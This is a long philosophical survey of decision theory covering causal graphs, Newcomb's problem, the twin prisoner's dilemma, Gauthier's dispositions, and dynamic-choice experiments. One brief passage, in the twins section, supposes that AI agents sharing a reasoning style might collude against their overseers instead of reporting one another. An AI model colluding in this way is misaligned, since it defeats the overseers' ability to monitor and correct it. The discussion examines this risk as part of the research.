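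But people do predict their own acts. Someone can be sure of brushing their teeth tonight or driving on the right tomorrow. We also explain other people's acts by their beliefs and desires, and Spohn sees no reason why an agent shouldn't explain her own the same way. He therefore adds a decision node before each act to represent the beliefs and desires from which the agent forms her intention. In this "reflexive" graph, the decision node is the act's only direct cause, but the node may have other effects.

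The toxin puzzle shows what the extra node does. If the woman decides at noon, her decision affects only whether she drinks, and she should decline. If she decides before midnight, arrows run from her decision through the scanner to the prize, and through the drinking to the illness. The prize outweighs the illness, so she should decide to drink. For Spohn, having decided includes refusing to reconsider. An observer may report that a woman sincerely intended to marry her fiancé and changed her mind a fortnight later, but the woman herself can't expect both decisions, because if she foresees changing her mind, she hasn't yet decided to marry him.

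This makes the graph a fairly direct picture of a commitment, but it doesn't answer Kavka's doubt that a person with no reason to drink could decide to drink. Someone who thinks the woman will decide afresh at noon, whatever she resolves tonight, will draw the other graph.

In Newcomb's problem, Spohn draws arrows from the decision to both the act and the prediction. Eells had also included a decision node, but he drew an earlier, unknown factor as the cause of both the decision and the prediction. That graph supports his argument for taking both boxes. In Spohn's graph, deciding on one box leads the predictor to put the million in, so a causal decision theorist should decide on one box.

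Spohn compares three stories about smoking. In the first, smoking causes cancer, so one shouldn't smoke. In the second, as in the smoking lesion, a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, so a person who wants to smoke should. In the third, the desire itself causes cancer by a route other than smoking, and Spohn says a rational person would neither want to smoke nor smoke. He matches Eells's graph to the second story and his own to the third. The comparison helps explain the arrows in the two graphs, but it assumes that a person can get rid of a desire because having it is dangerous.

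Spohn also wants to recover an ordinary graph by deleting the decision node. When a modeller deletes a common cause, its two effects remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. The arrow would normally run from the earlier event, the prediction, to the later one, the act. But acts have no causes in an ordinary decision graph, so that arrow would be deleted too. Spohn instead draws it from the act to the prediction and calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the common cause that doesn't represent backward causation. He argues that the arrow would remain if the decision's side effect came after the act, and that timing shouldn't matter. That is true, but a critic can treat the two cases alike by deleting the arrow in both. The shadow arrow is useful only to someone who already thinks that an agent who chooses the act also chooses the decision behind it.

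Spohn admits a difficulty. The agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, and a decision she makes then can't have influenced the prediction. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. Likewise, people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) objects in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that people can reconsider a view they held and reach a quite different conclusion.

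Neal's objection seems right about most people. Spohn's reply is more plausible for an agent whose way of reasoning fixes its answer in advance. But then the predictor is responding to that way of reasoning, which exists before any decision about the boxes, so a graph of the problem should have a variable for it.

### A mechanism behind each variable

Mechanised causal graphs include a variable for the agent's disposition. Each ordinary, or "object-level", variable in these graphs has a mechanism variable, whose value determines how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the weather might be a 0.4 probability of rain. The mechanism for an act is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In a problem with one decision, this rule is the agent's whole policy.

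*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts on the middle of three squares and sets off to the left or right, but one time in four it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so a mouse that has learned this goes right. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese to the left in a single trial, she intervenes on an object-level variable, and the mouse still goes right. If she lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 in every trial, she intervenes on a mechanism, and the mouse starts going left once it has had time to learn. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism that determines the cheese's position to the mouse's decision rule.

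In problems with a predictor, an arrow also leaves the decision rule. The first two graphs below are the ones MacDermott and colleagues draw for Newcomb's problem and its transparent version. The same format can represent the simpler counterparts of these problems.

- Newcomb's problem: the rule influences the act, and it also influences the mechanism behind the prediction, which determines the prediction. The act and the prediction determine the payoff.
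- Transparent boxes: the graph has the same arrows and one more, from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees whether the million is there.
- Boxes filled by a coin toss: no arrow runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the contents.
- Smoking lesion: the lesion influences the rule and the cancer. The rule influences the act, and the act and the cancer determine the payoff.

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have the same decision tree and payoffs, but their causal graphs differ. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the prediction, whereas in the smoking lesion, an arrow runs from the lesion to the decision rule.

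### Three calculations

Let A be the act, R the decision rule, O what the agent has observed and U the payoff. MacDermott and colleagues characterise the main decision theories by what each one does to the graph:

- Evidential decision theory conditions on the act and maximises E[U | A = a, O = o].
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the act and maximises E[U | do(A = a), O = o].
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the rule and maximises E[U | do(R = r)], without conditioning on what the agent has observed.

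In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, conditioning on the act gives

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000;

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

The act is evidence about the rule, and the rule influences the prediction, so learning the act changes the probability that the box is full. Intervening on the act deletes the arrow from the rule to the act. The box is then full with the same probability *p* whatever the agent does, so the expected payoffs are 1,000,000*p* for taking one box and 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 for taking both. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the prediction. The expected payoffs are then 990,000 and 11,000, as in the evidential calculation, but here they describe the effects of having a rule.

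For the transparent boxes, the best rule is to take one box if both are full and both boxes otherwise. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. The table below also includes the smoking lesion, on the earlier assumption that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

| Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
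| Condition on the act | One box (990,000 against 11,000) | Both boxes (1,001,000 against 1,000,000) | Don't smoke (990,000 against 11,000) |
| Intervene on the act | Both boxes (1,000 more) | Both boxes (1,000 more) | Smoke (1,000 more) |
| Intervene on the rule | One box (990,000 against 11,000) | One box (990,010 against 11,000) | Smoke (1,000 more) |

Only the last row gives different answers for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Intervening on the rule deletes the arrow from the lesion to the rule but keeps the arrow from the rule to the prediction. If a coin toss determines what is in the boxes, taking both is best under this calculation, since the rule no longer affects their contents.

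MacDermott and colleagues count it as an advantage of conditioning that an evidential decision theorist needs only ordinary observations of similar agents. But conditioning also has the weakness that it can't evaluate an act with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent who is already certain she will take both boxes can't evaluate taking one, and so takes both, which makes her choice depend on what she expected to choose. Intervening avoids this problem because it sets the act or the rule whatever its earlier probability.

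### What the predictor tracks

The arrow to the prediction starts at the rule rather than the act, even though the predictor is trying to predict the act. This choice makes little difference with opaque boxes, but with transparent boxes an arrow from the act would create a loop, because the prediction also influences the act.

The loop causes trouble. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box, and the agent sees whether box B is full before choosing. The agent could follow any of four rules.

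| Agent's rule | Predictions that would come true | Box B if the predictor asks only what the agent does on seeing it full |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | "One box" | Full |
| Always take both | "Both" | Empty |
| One box if B is full, both if it is empty | Either | Full |
| Both if B is full, one box if it is empty | Neither | Empty |

The agent with the last rule falsifies every prediction, so nobody can truthfully stipulate that the predictor is 99% accurate about this agent's act. For the agent with the third rule, both predictions are self-fulfilling, and the story doesn't determine whether the box is full. Some writers ban the last rule. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to have accurate predictions depend on the rule, for instance on how the agent would respond to a full box. All four rules then have a definite result, and the graph has no loop. The agent with the last rule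 finds box B empty and leaves with nothing, and the predictor was right about what this agent would have done with a full box.

### Twins, and two kinds of dependence

A decision rule is part of a physical agent, but two agents can share the same rule. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's.

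MacDermott and colleagues model the twins as two agents with identical source code, which compiles into the same policy for each. They distinguish two meanings of intervening on "my policy". The first is changing what the code compiles into in this agent but not in the twin. The source code is then a common cause of the two policies, with no arrow between them, and defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The second is changing what the code compiles into wherever it runs. The graph then has an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's, so the agent chooses between $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting.

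The two kinds of dependence are called physical and logical. Logical dependence can exist without any shared history. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, people and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could each build a calculator, and the two machines would give the same answer to the same sum. A match in colour between the calculators wouldn't be a logical dependence, because we can imagine painting one green without the other changing colour.

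Functional decision theory therefore combines two ideas, which come apart in the taxonomy of MacDermott and colleagues.

| What the agent does to the graph | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the act, physical arrows | Both | Both | Defect |
| Intervenes on the act, logical arrows | One box | Both | Cooperate |
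| Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the rule, physical arrows | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on the rule, logical arrows (functional decision theory) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless agent chooses a rule, which is enough to handle the transparent-box problem. To handle the twin problem, she must also either use logical arrows or treat her rule as evidence about her twin's.

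The entries for physical arrows assume that the predictor responds to the agent's policy. If she had instead read the source code before it compiled, the code would be a common cause of the policy and the prediction, as it is for the twins. Intervening on the compiled policy would then not change the prediction, and the agent would take both boxes. A modeller who uses physical arrows therefore has to specify exactly what the predictor examined.

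MacDermott and colleagues are interested in these problems because other agents can copy or inspect an artificial agent's code, whereas human beings rarely meet exact copies of themselves. They also mention a risk to some proposals for keeping artificial agents honest by having them police one another. These proposals rely on each agent doing best by reporting the others, but agents that reason like the cooperating twins might collude against their overseers instead.

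### Several decision rules at once

Causal games extend the format to several agents, each with its own decision rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Lewis Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a worker who may be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. The best hiring rule depends on which workers go to university, and the worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires, so the graph has arrows in both directions between the two rules.

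This loop is less troubling than the one with the transparent boxes. For each agent, the modeller specifies which rules it might adopt given everyone else's. If every agent adopts a best response, the consistent solutions are the game's Nash equilibria, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own rule. A game may have more than one equilibrium, so a question about it may need a separate answer for each. Modellers can also make a weaker assumption, such as that each agent adopts a nearly optimal rule.

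The effect of an intervention can depend on who knows about it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows some players to see an intervention before they choose their rules while others don't. It represents commitment as an agent fixing its policy before the game begins. If the modeller sets the hitchhiker's rule to "pay in town" and the driver sees this, she stops. If she doesn't see it, she acts on the rule she expected him to have. Unlike a precommitment, the intervention neither removes his option to refuse nor changes the payoff from refusing. But it overrides the assumption that he chooses a best response in town. The model can represent a committed traveller and show how others respond to him, but it doesn't explain why he keeps to the rule when refusing would leave him better off.

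### Where the arrows come from

Spohn and Eells drew different graphs for the same story, so they gave different advice. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that modellers often just assume a causal model without much justification. They propose experimenting instead, by changing one mechanism, giving the system a chance to adapt, and seeing which other mechanisms change. The result can still depend on what the experimenter includes in the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

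*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more basic objection that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism variable. A modeller can write the mouse example with mechanism variables or with ordinary ones, keeping the same causal structure, yet the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in only one of the two versions. This is a serious problem for a method of detecting agents, but less serious for Newcomb's problem, where the arrow from the agent's disposition to the prediction matters regardless of how the disposition is labelled.

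Whether that arrow exists depends on how the predictor works, which the usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and Neal argues that a real predictor could reach that accuracy using statistics on things like people's ages, school grades and birthplaces. In a graph of that case, a person's background influences both the prediction and her decision rule, and no arrow runs from the rule to the prediction. Even an agent who intervenes on her rule should then take both boxes. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that a causal decision theorist should then take one box, as in the example from Cooper and colleagues. "Newcomb's problem" therefore covers cases with different graphs, and stating the predictor's accuracy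 doesn't identify which case the agent is in.

Physical arrows can be tested by experiment. An experimenter can learn the effects of an act by assigning acts at random, provided the predictor couldn't have foreseen the assignment, and the effects of a rule by assigning rules at random before the predictor makes her prediction. No one knows of a comparable test for logical arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and MacDermott and colleagues say that functional decision theorists can't yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn what it needs to know. They suggest conditioning on the rule as an adequate substitute, since it needs no logical arrows and seems to give different advice only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion, where having a rule of smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

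Even if everyone agrees on the graph for Newcomb's problem, including the arrow from the rule to the prediction, the three calculations still differ because the graph doesn't specify which variable the agent sets when she chooses. A causal decision theorist can say that the rule has already affected the prediction by the time the agent stands before the boxes, so she can choose only the act. A functional decision theorist answers that the act is the rule's output, so the agent can't suppose a different act while holding the rule fixed.

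Sjölander tries to compare theories more objectively by adding a variable for the decision theory an agent follows. He then asks how a whole population would fare if someone imposed one theory on all of them, perhaps through education. Under certain assumptions, his own theory does best by this measure. It tells agents to maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual payoff. The measure makes clear what it means for a theory to do well, but imposing a theory on people changes their dispositions. A causal decision theorist who thinks that an agent facing the boxes can choose only her act has no reason to accept these scores as a measure of which act is rational.

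## Does a beneficial disposition make the resulting act rational?

Sjölander scores a decision theory by how well a population does when someone imposes the theory on it. Gauthier had applied a similar test to individuals in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), but he went further and inferred which acts are rational from which dispositions do well. People who accept that inference have to build the agent's disposition into the theory of choice. People who reject it can still include the disposition in a graph, as what the driver responds to, and advise the traveller to refuse to pay once he is in town.

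### From dispositions to acts

With the driver who reads dispositions correctly 90% of the time, Gauthier's argument runs like this:

1. A disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any alternative disposition.
2. A traveller disposed to pay can expect 8.1, and one disposed to refuse can expect 1.0.
3. So the disposition to pay is the rational one.
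4. If a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational.
5. So it is rational to pay in town, although paying brings 9 and refusing brings 10.

Parfit can accept everything down to step 3, since he agrees that it is rational to become trustworthy. The dispute is about step 4.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates Gauthier's idea in terms of plans: an agent should perform an act if the best plan at some earlier time included it. Gauthier doesn't specify which earlier time, and the answer can depend on it. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box if the agent plans before the prediction, and to take both if she plans after it.

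Gauthier defended step 4 in "Assure and Threaten" (1994) with an example from David Hume, which Thoma (2017) sets out in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*. Two farmers would each gain by helping the other with the harvest. Farmer A's field ripens first, so B would have to help first. Once A's crop is in, A will do better by staying at home. B foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone. A could promise to return the favour, but on Gauthier's view he can promise sincerely only if he expects to have a reason to keep his word. He will have no such reason if his reasons come only from what he stands to gain at the time. A therefore does better with a way of deliberating that sometimes supports acting against his preference, and Gauthier counts an act as rational if the best way of deliberating supports it.

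Gauthier proposes that, when the time comes to act, A compare how he will do if he keeps his assurance with how he would have done if he had never given it. He is free to break his word only if keeping it would leave him worse off than never having given it. A therefore helps, since without the assurance he would have harvested alone, and the traveller pays, since he would otherwise still be in the desert.

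This is weaker than the 1986 argument. Suppose a woman threatens an attacker with retaliation that would also do her great harm, and the attacker isn't deterred. Retaliating would now leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat, so under the two questions she is no longer bound to carry it out. Greene regards this as a defect, because an attacker who can read her disposition will know that she won't retaliate.

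### Temptation and the toxin

Bratman wanted an account of plans that would give a dieter reason to refuse a slice of cake without implying that anyone has reason to drink Kavka's toxin. He proposed a no-regret condition in "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998). An agent has reason to stick to a plan against her present preference if she expects that, at the plan's end, she would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having dropped it.

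Thoma's example of temptation fits the condition well. At the start of a coffee break, an agent most wants to watch one episode of a television show, and would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she would rather watch another than stop, but after the second, she wishes she had stopped at one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice explains how such reversals can come from how people discount the future. As a small reward gets close, its value can rise so steeply that it overtakes the value of a larger, later one. If the reversal is temporary, the agent can predict her own regret.

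In the toxin puzzle, the money is already in the bank by the afternoon, so a person who drinks the toxin won't be glad of it that evening, and one who doesn't won't regret abstaining. The plan to drink therefore fails Bratman's condition, however profitable it was to have the plan.

To justify giving the agent's view at the end of the plan more weight than her view in the middle, Bratman draws on the idea that a planning agent cares, when she acts, about how she will later see her conduct. Most people care about that to some extent, but the condition seems not to apply to someone who doesn't care at all.

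### Where the disposition pays and the act does not

Parfit's best-known case against step 4 is in *Reasons and Persons*. An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to hurt his children unless he opens the safe. Opening it may not save them, since the robber has a motive to kill the witnesses, and the police are some minutes away. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him thoroughly irrational, and he begs the robber to carry on hurting the people he loves. Because threats no longer work on him, the robber's best course is to flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he says and does under its influence is still irrational.

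A defender of Gauthier can reply that the drug works by preventing deliberation, while Gauthier's claim is about ways of deliberating. Parfit's other case, which Chappell retells with some changes in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Tom visibly carries out all his threats, whatever the consequences for himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, but later takes a pill that gives him an equally visible disposition to ignore threats, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens him anyway. Joe ignores the threat, and both of them die.

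Joe's disposition may well have been a good one to acquire. If each day of shining shoes lowers his payoff by *s* and death would lower it by *L*, ignoring threats has the higher expected payoff as long as the daily chance of a glitch is below *s*/*L*. But when Tom is there with the bomb, Joe can save his life by shining shoes.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives an example with more extreme odds. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would take Right, and wrote a note explaining this. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. This policy saves $100 almost every time, and it is better than taking Right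 unless avoiding the fire is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one. In a comment on the essay, Demski replies that a decision problem ought to come with a definite account of how agents end up in it. By the probabilities in that account, agents who take Left do best.

The table applies four standards to the cases so far. It scores dispositions in the television example by the viewer's initial preferences. Where Bratman's condition does not support a plan, the table shows the agent following her present preference.

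| Case | Judge the act alone | Act on the best disposition (Gauthier, 1986) | Keep the plan unless worse off than without it (Gauthier, 1994) | No-regret condition (Bratman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second episode | Watch | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Toxin, money in the bank | Decline | Drink | Drink | Decline |
| Traveller in town | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Joe, threatened by mistake | Shine the shoes | Ignore the threat | Shine the shoes | Shine the shoes |

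Many people will think that the traveller should pay and that Joe should give in, and only Gauthier's later standard supports both verdicts. It also implies that the traveller's counterpart should drink the toxin. And it makes Joe's pill useless, because Tom can see that Joe would give in to an actual threat and so has good reason to make one.

### Success as a test of rationality

Greene defends the general idea that a decision theory should be judged by its results, and compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a treatment. An experiment varies one thing, controls for whatever that thing doesn't affect, and compares the results. If the experimenter in Newcomb's problem varies the act, the contents of the boxes stay fixed, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory that people use, the predictions change too, and people whose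 theory recommends taking one box tend to get $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene sees the dispute as being over which variable to test.

In the smoking lesion problem, neither experiment changes who has the lesion, so smoking does better in both. Greene counts this in the approach's favour because the approach explains the usual verdict instead of appealing to intuition.

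An agent can lose money because her beliefs are false or because she runs out of time to calculate, and neither counts against her decision theory. Greene therefore sets the experiment in an imagined world where the agent's probabilities match the chances and she can calculate without limit. The rewards also must not depend on the theory itself. This excludes a demon who kills causal decision theorists and the demon in Chappell's article who tortures anyone above a minimum level of rationality. Newcomb's problem is allowed because the predictor rewards the predicted choice of one box, whatever reasoning leads to it. Greene therefore rejects the complaint that she rewards irrationality, and thinks that people who judge acts by their effects should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

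Not everyone accepts the restriction. A 2026 post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a government that tortures everyone who believes functional decision theory, and a critic replies that one can invent such a government for any theory. The reply seems right, but it doesn't apply to Joe's case, which passes Greene's test of fairness because Tom responds only to what Joe would do when threatened. If slips are rare enough, theories that recommend ignoring threats do better on average, and a success-first theorist apparently has to tell Joe to let the bomb go off.

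The experiment also needs a starting point. Greene starts it when an agent can first adopt a theory, and concludes that a prediction made before someone's birth tests whatever produced her instead of her own rationality. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, which picks a policy using the agent's probabilities before any evidence, faces a related difficulty. Suppose the predictor acts at noon on 1 July 2017, and the agent judges policies by what they would cause. A one-box policy can help only if she chooses it before then. With a near-perfect predictor, she should prefer it if her probability that the prediction is still in the future exceeds 0.001, but it's hard to say what that probability should be when she has no evidence at all.

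Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, argues that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a way of choosing rational, partly by analogy with belief. Careful methods sometimes lead to false beliefs, and careless ones to true beliefs, so a belief's truth doesn't settle whether it is rational. Gauthier had denied that action works the same way. A person in Stalin's Russia might recognise that his life would go better if he believed the party's claims against the evidence, and still think it irrational to believe them. But nobody can recognise that a lottery ticket will win and still think it irrational to buy. Verbeek answers that success in action should be compared with the truth of a belief, not with the benefits of holding it. Nobody can recognise that a claim is true while a sensible method leads her to reject it.

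Verbeek concludes that a rational procedure requires a justified belief that it will succeed, not actual success. Gauthier could accept much of this, because his definition already refers to what a person can expect. Verbeek's examples are more troubling for him. In each, a person likes one plan best at the outset but will later prefer to depart from it, and could avoid that later choice by taking a second-best option now. The examples suggest that this pattern of preferences doesn't determine what would count as success.

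The first person wants to keep her largest possible regret small. She can take gamble B now, or give it up and choose between A and C. The payoffs depend on which of three events occurs, and she has no idea how likely each one is.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret with all three available | Largest regret with B gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 1 | 9 | |
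| C | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

An agent who minimizes regret would plan to take option A, but once option B is gone, C would give her less regret. Verbeek thinks she should still carry out the plan, because she could have had B and may still regret passing it up. A potential addict, by contrast, would like to try a drug once and stop, but he shouldn't count on his willpower and should abstain. Mark, a boy who finds girls repulsive and dreads the day he won't, could enrol in an all-male military school, but Verbeek advises him to let his preferences change.

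So the same pattern calls for a resolute chooser in one case, a sophisticated chooser in another and a naive chooser in a third. A modeller could reply that the addict's tree should leave out the option of stopping, and that Mark's early preferences deserve little weight because he doesn't know what he is missing. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on facts that a list of preferences at each node doesn't contain.

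### Whose preferences score the disposition?

Thoma raises this point against Gauthier. The farmers want the same things throughout, so they have a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating, but the television viewer's standard changes. At the start, the best way of deliberating is one that makes her stop after one episode. After that episode, the best way is one that lets her watch another. If instrumental rationality means doing well by the preferences one has when one acts, she can't say when she is tempted that resisting is best by her own standard.

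Gauthier suggested in 1997 that someone tempted to watch another episode should consult her "vanishing-point preferences". Even while giving in today, she would prefer to watch only one episode tomorrow, and a rule of always resisting serves her better than a rule of always giving in. Thoma replies that she would prefer a rule with a single exception, for today, to either of these. Instrumental rationality doesn't forbid such a rule, unless she happens to want to treat similar cases alike.

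McClennen's defence appeals to cooperation between a person's successive selves, or time slices. A sophisticated viewer foresees that watching one episode would lead her to watch a second, so she watches none. Yet at every stage she would rather watch one episode than none, so all her selves gain if the later one resists. Thoma finds the comparison with cooperation hard to sustain. If the selves are separate agents, the later one promised nothing, and she is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has finished his field unasked. If they are one person, she has changed her mind, and her earlier plan lapses just as a promise to help a neighbour does when the neighbour no longer wants the help.

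Thoma herself suggests that preferences can misrepresent what a person more basically desires. If the viewer's desire to get her work done has outweighed the pull of the show all along, stopping is the best means to her ends, and no special theory of plans is needed to justify it. In *Advice for the Steady* (2017), Thoma extends this idea to the standard axioms, arguing that they bind only people who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. Hammond's conditions would then be good advice for some agents and optional for others.

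This is a persuasive criticism of two-tier arguments about temptation. It doesn't apply to the hitchhiker or the farmers, because their preferences don't change, and Thoma doesn't claim otherwise.

### Assessing and guiding

Someone looking over a whole life can see that resolute people do well, but the person at the node has to decide what to do now. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice brings two jobs of decision theory, evaluating choices and guiding action, into conflict, because it looks compelling from the first perspective but could guide action only from the second. Bermúdez had already drawn a stronger conclusion in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), arguing that a version of the theory supplemented to deal with such problems can't play any of its roles, because those roles depend on one another. The review of the book in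 Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds that further step less convincing.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou defends resoluteness and doubts that assessments of acts conflict with assessments of ways of deliberating. If rational agents can resolve on a course and follow through, paying to remove options may be needlessly roundabout. What a person is doing at a given moment also usually extends beyond that moment. Andreou argues that a critic who judges both acts and ways of deliberating as wholes, or both as they unfold, won't reach opposite verdicts.

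Warren Quinn's self-torturer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a good test of whether a beneficial disposition makes the resulting act rational. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can raise the setting by one and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are agony. Each increase looks worthwhile when judged as a single step, and so does a rule of always accepting the next one, but both the climb as a whole and the rule that produces it are disastrous. The verdicts on the act and the rule conflict only if someone judges the rule by the whole climb and the act by a single step.

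Andreou's approach fits the hitchhiker less well. It might describe him as partway through buying a ride home, an act that began in the desert. A causal decision theorist will answer that he has already had the ride and can now choose only whether to pay.

### One question or two?

MacAskill proposes reconciling the two sides by distinguishing a standard for right acts from a good procedure for making decisions. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill reads causal and evidential decision theory as standards for acts. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking about procedures when they ask whether we should hide decision theory textbooks from people we love, in case they adopt the "correct" theory and do worse.

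MacAskill prefers a "global" version of causal decision theory, which can assess anything by its expected payoff. On this view, the right act in town is to refuse to pay, even though the right sort of person to be is one who pays. MacAskill sees no paradox here, because the act and the disposition are different things. Thornley questions whether the parallel move in ethics gains much, and argues that two standard objections to judging only acts don't justify it. One of those objections is that judging only acts gives no guidance on what sort of person to be.

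The AI researcher Cole Wyeth makes similar distinctions. *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful?* distinguishes action theories, which are for finding the best action, from policy theories, which are for finding the best policy when the environment may read it, and agent theories, which are for finding the best way to build the agent physically. In *Action Theory Is Not Policy Theory Is Not Agent Theory*, Wyeth classes causal decision theory as an action theory and evidential decision theory as sometimes a policy theory, and finds the debate over which is better rather silly. Demski, who disagrees with this way of settling the debate, reports from conversation that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a view similar to Wyeth's.

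Demski's reply starts from what makes something a single agent. An agent's decisions belong together because they serve shared purposes, much as a heart pumps blood and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Good advice to an agent shouldn't set some of its decisions against others. Demski considers testing for this by asking whether some other procedure would be better by the agent's own standards at every point where it has to choose. If so, its decisions are working against one another.

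The test counts against refusing in the symmetrical mugging, where refusing leaves the agent poorer whichever way the coin lands. It also counts against the sophisticated television viewer, though there it amounts to McClennen's standard and raises Thoma's question of why she should care what she wanted earlier. It does not count against the traveller's refusal if his preferences in town take the rescue as given, because refusing is then better from that point and no procedure improves on it at every point. Demski offers the test as only one way to spell out the idea, but extending it to the traveller would require explaining why his choice in town should serve his earlier self in the desert.

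Payoffs alone can't settle the disagreement between the truce and Demski's view, since both sides accept the same figures for acts and for policies. Much depends on whether a person can keep the disposition while believing that the act is a mistake. Parfit's drug and ordinary habits of honesty show that this is possible for some dispositions. Someone who pays her debts without analysing them can easily accept both of MacAskill's verdicts. But an agent that always works out which act is right and then does it can't follow both. If its theory implies that refusing to pay is right, it is disposed to refuse, and the driver can see that. Whoever designs such an agent therefore has to choose one verdict.

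The answer also depends on whether outcomes in branches that didn't happen can give an agent a reason once she knows they didn't happen. Anyone who tells Joe to ignore the bomb must accept that such outcomes can give him a reason. Those who deny this must tell the traveller to refuse to pay, or find a reason to pay that doesn't depend on what would have happened to a traveller who would refuse.

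## How people choose at later nodes: the experiments

Experimenters give people small decision trees and pay them according to what they choose. They compare three kinds of choice, which correspond to McClennen's Planned(n), Actual(n) and Fresh(n). At the start, subjects make a planned choice for a later node, and they make a final choice when they reach it. For an isolated choice, the experimenter presents the subtree from that node as a separate problem. Dynamic consistency requires planned and final choices to agree, and separability requires final and isolated choices to agree.

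### Choosing before and after the risk

Many of the experiments use the common-ratio effect, a close relative of the Allais problem. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) asked subjects about hypothetical gambles. When the options were £18 for certain and a 75% chance of £30, 54% chose the gamble. When both probabilities were divided by five, to a 20% chance of £18 and a 15% chance of £30, 88% chose the chance of £30. Expected utility theory allows a person to prefer either option, but requires the same preference in both choices.

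The same two problems can be connected by a series of intermediate ones. Suppose people first face an 80% risk of getting nothing, and those who get past it choose between £18 and the gamble. Someone who would take the £18 in isolation but prefers a 15% chance of £30 to a 20% chance of £18 must switch somewhere in the series. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) identify four principles that together rule out such a switch, and test them with real money. Separability requires people to choose the same way after the risk as they would in isolation. A principle they call timing independence requires people to make the same choice whether they plan it before the risk or make it afterwards. The other two principles concern how the problem is presented and whether people multiply the chances together.

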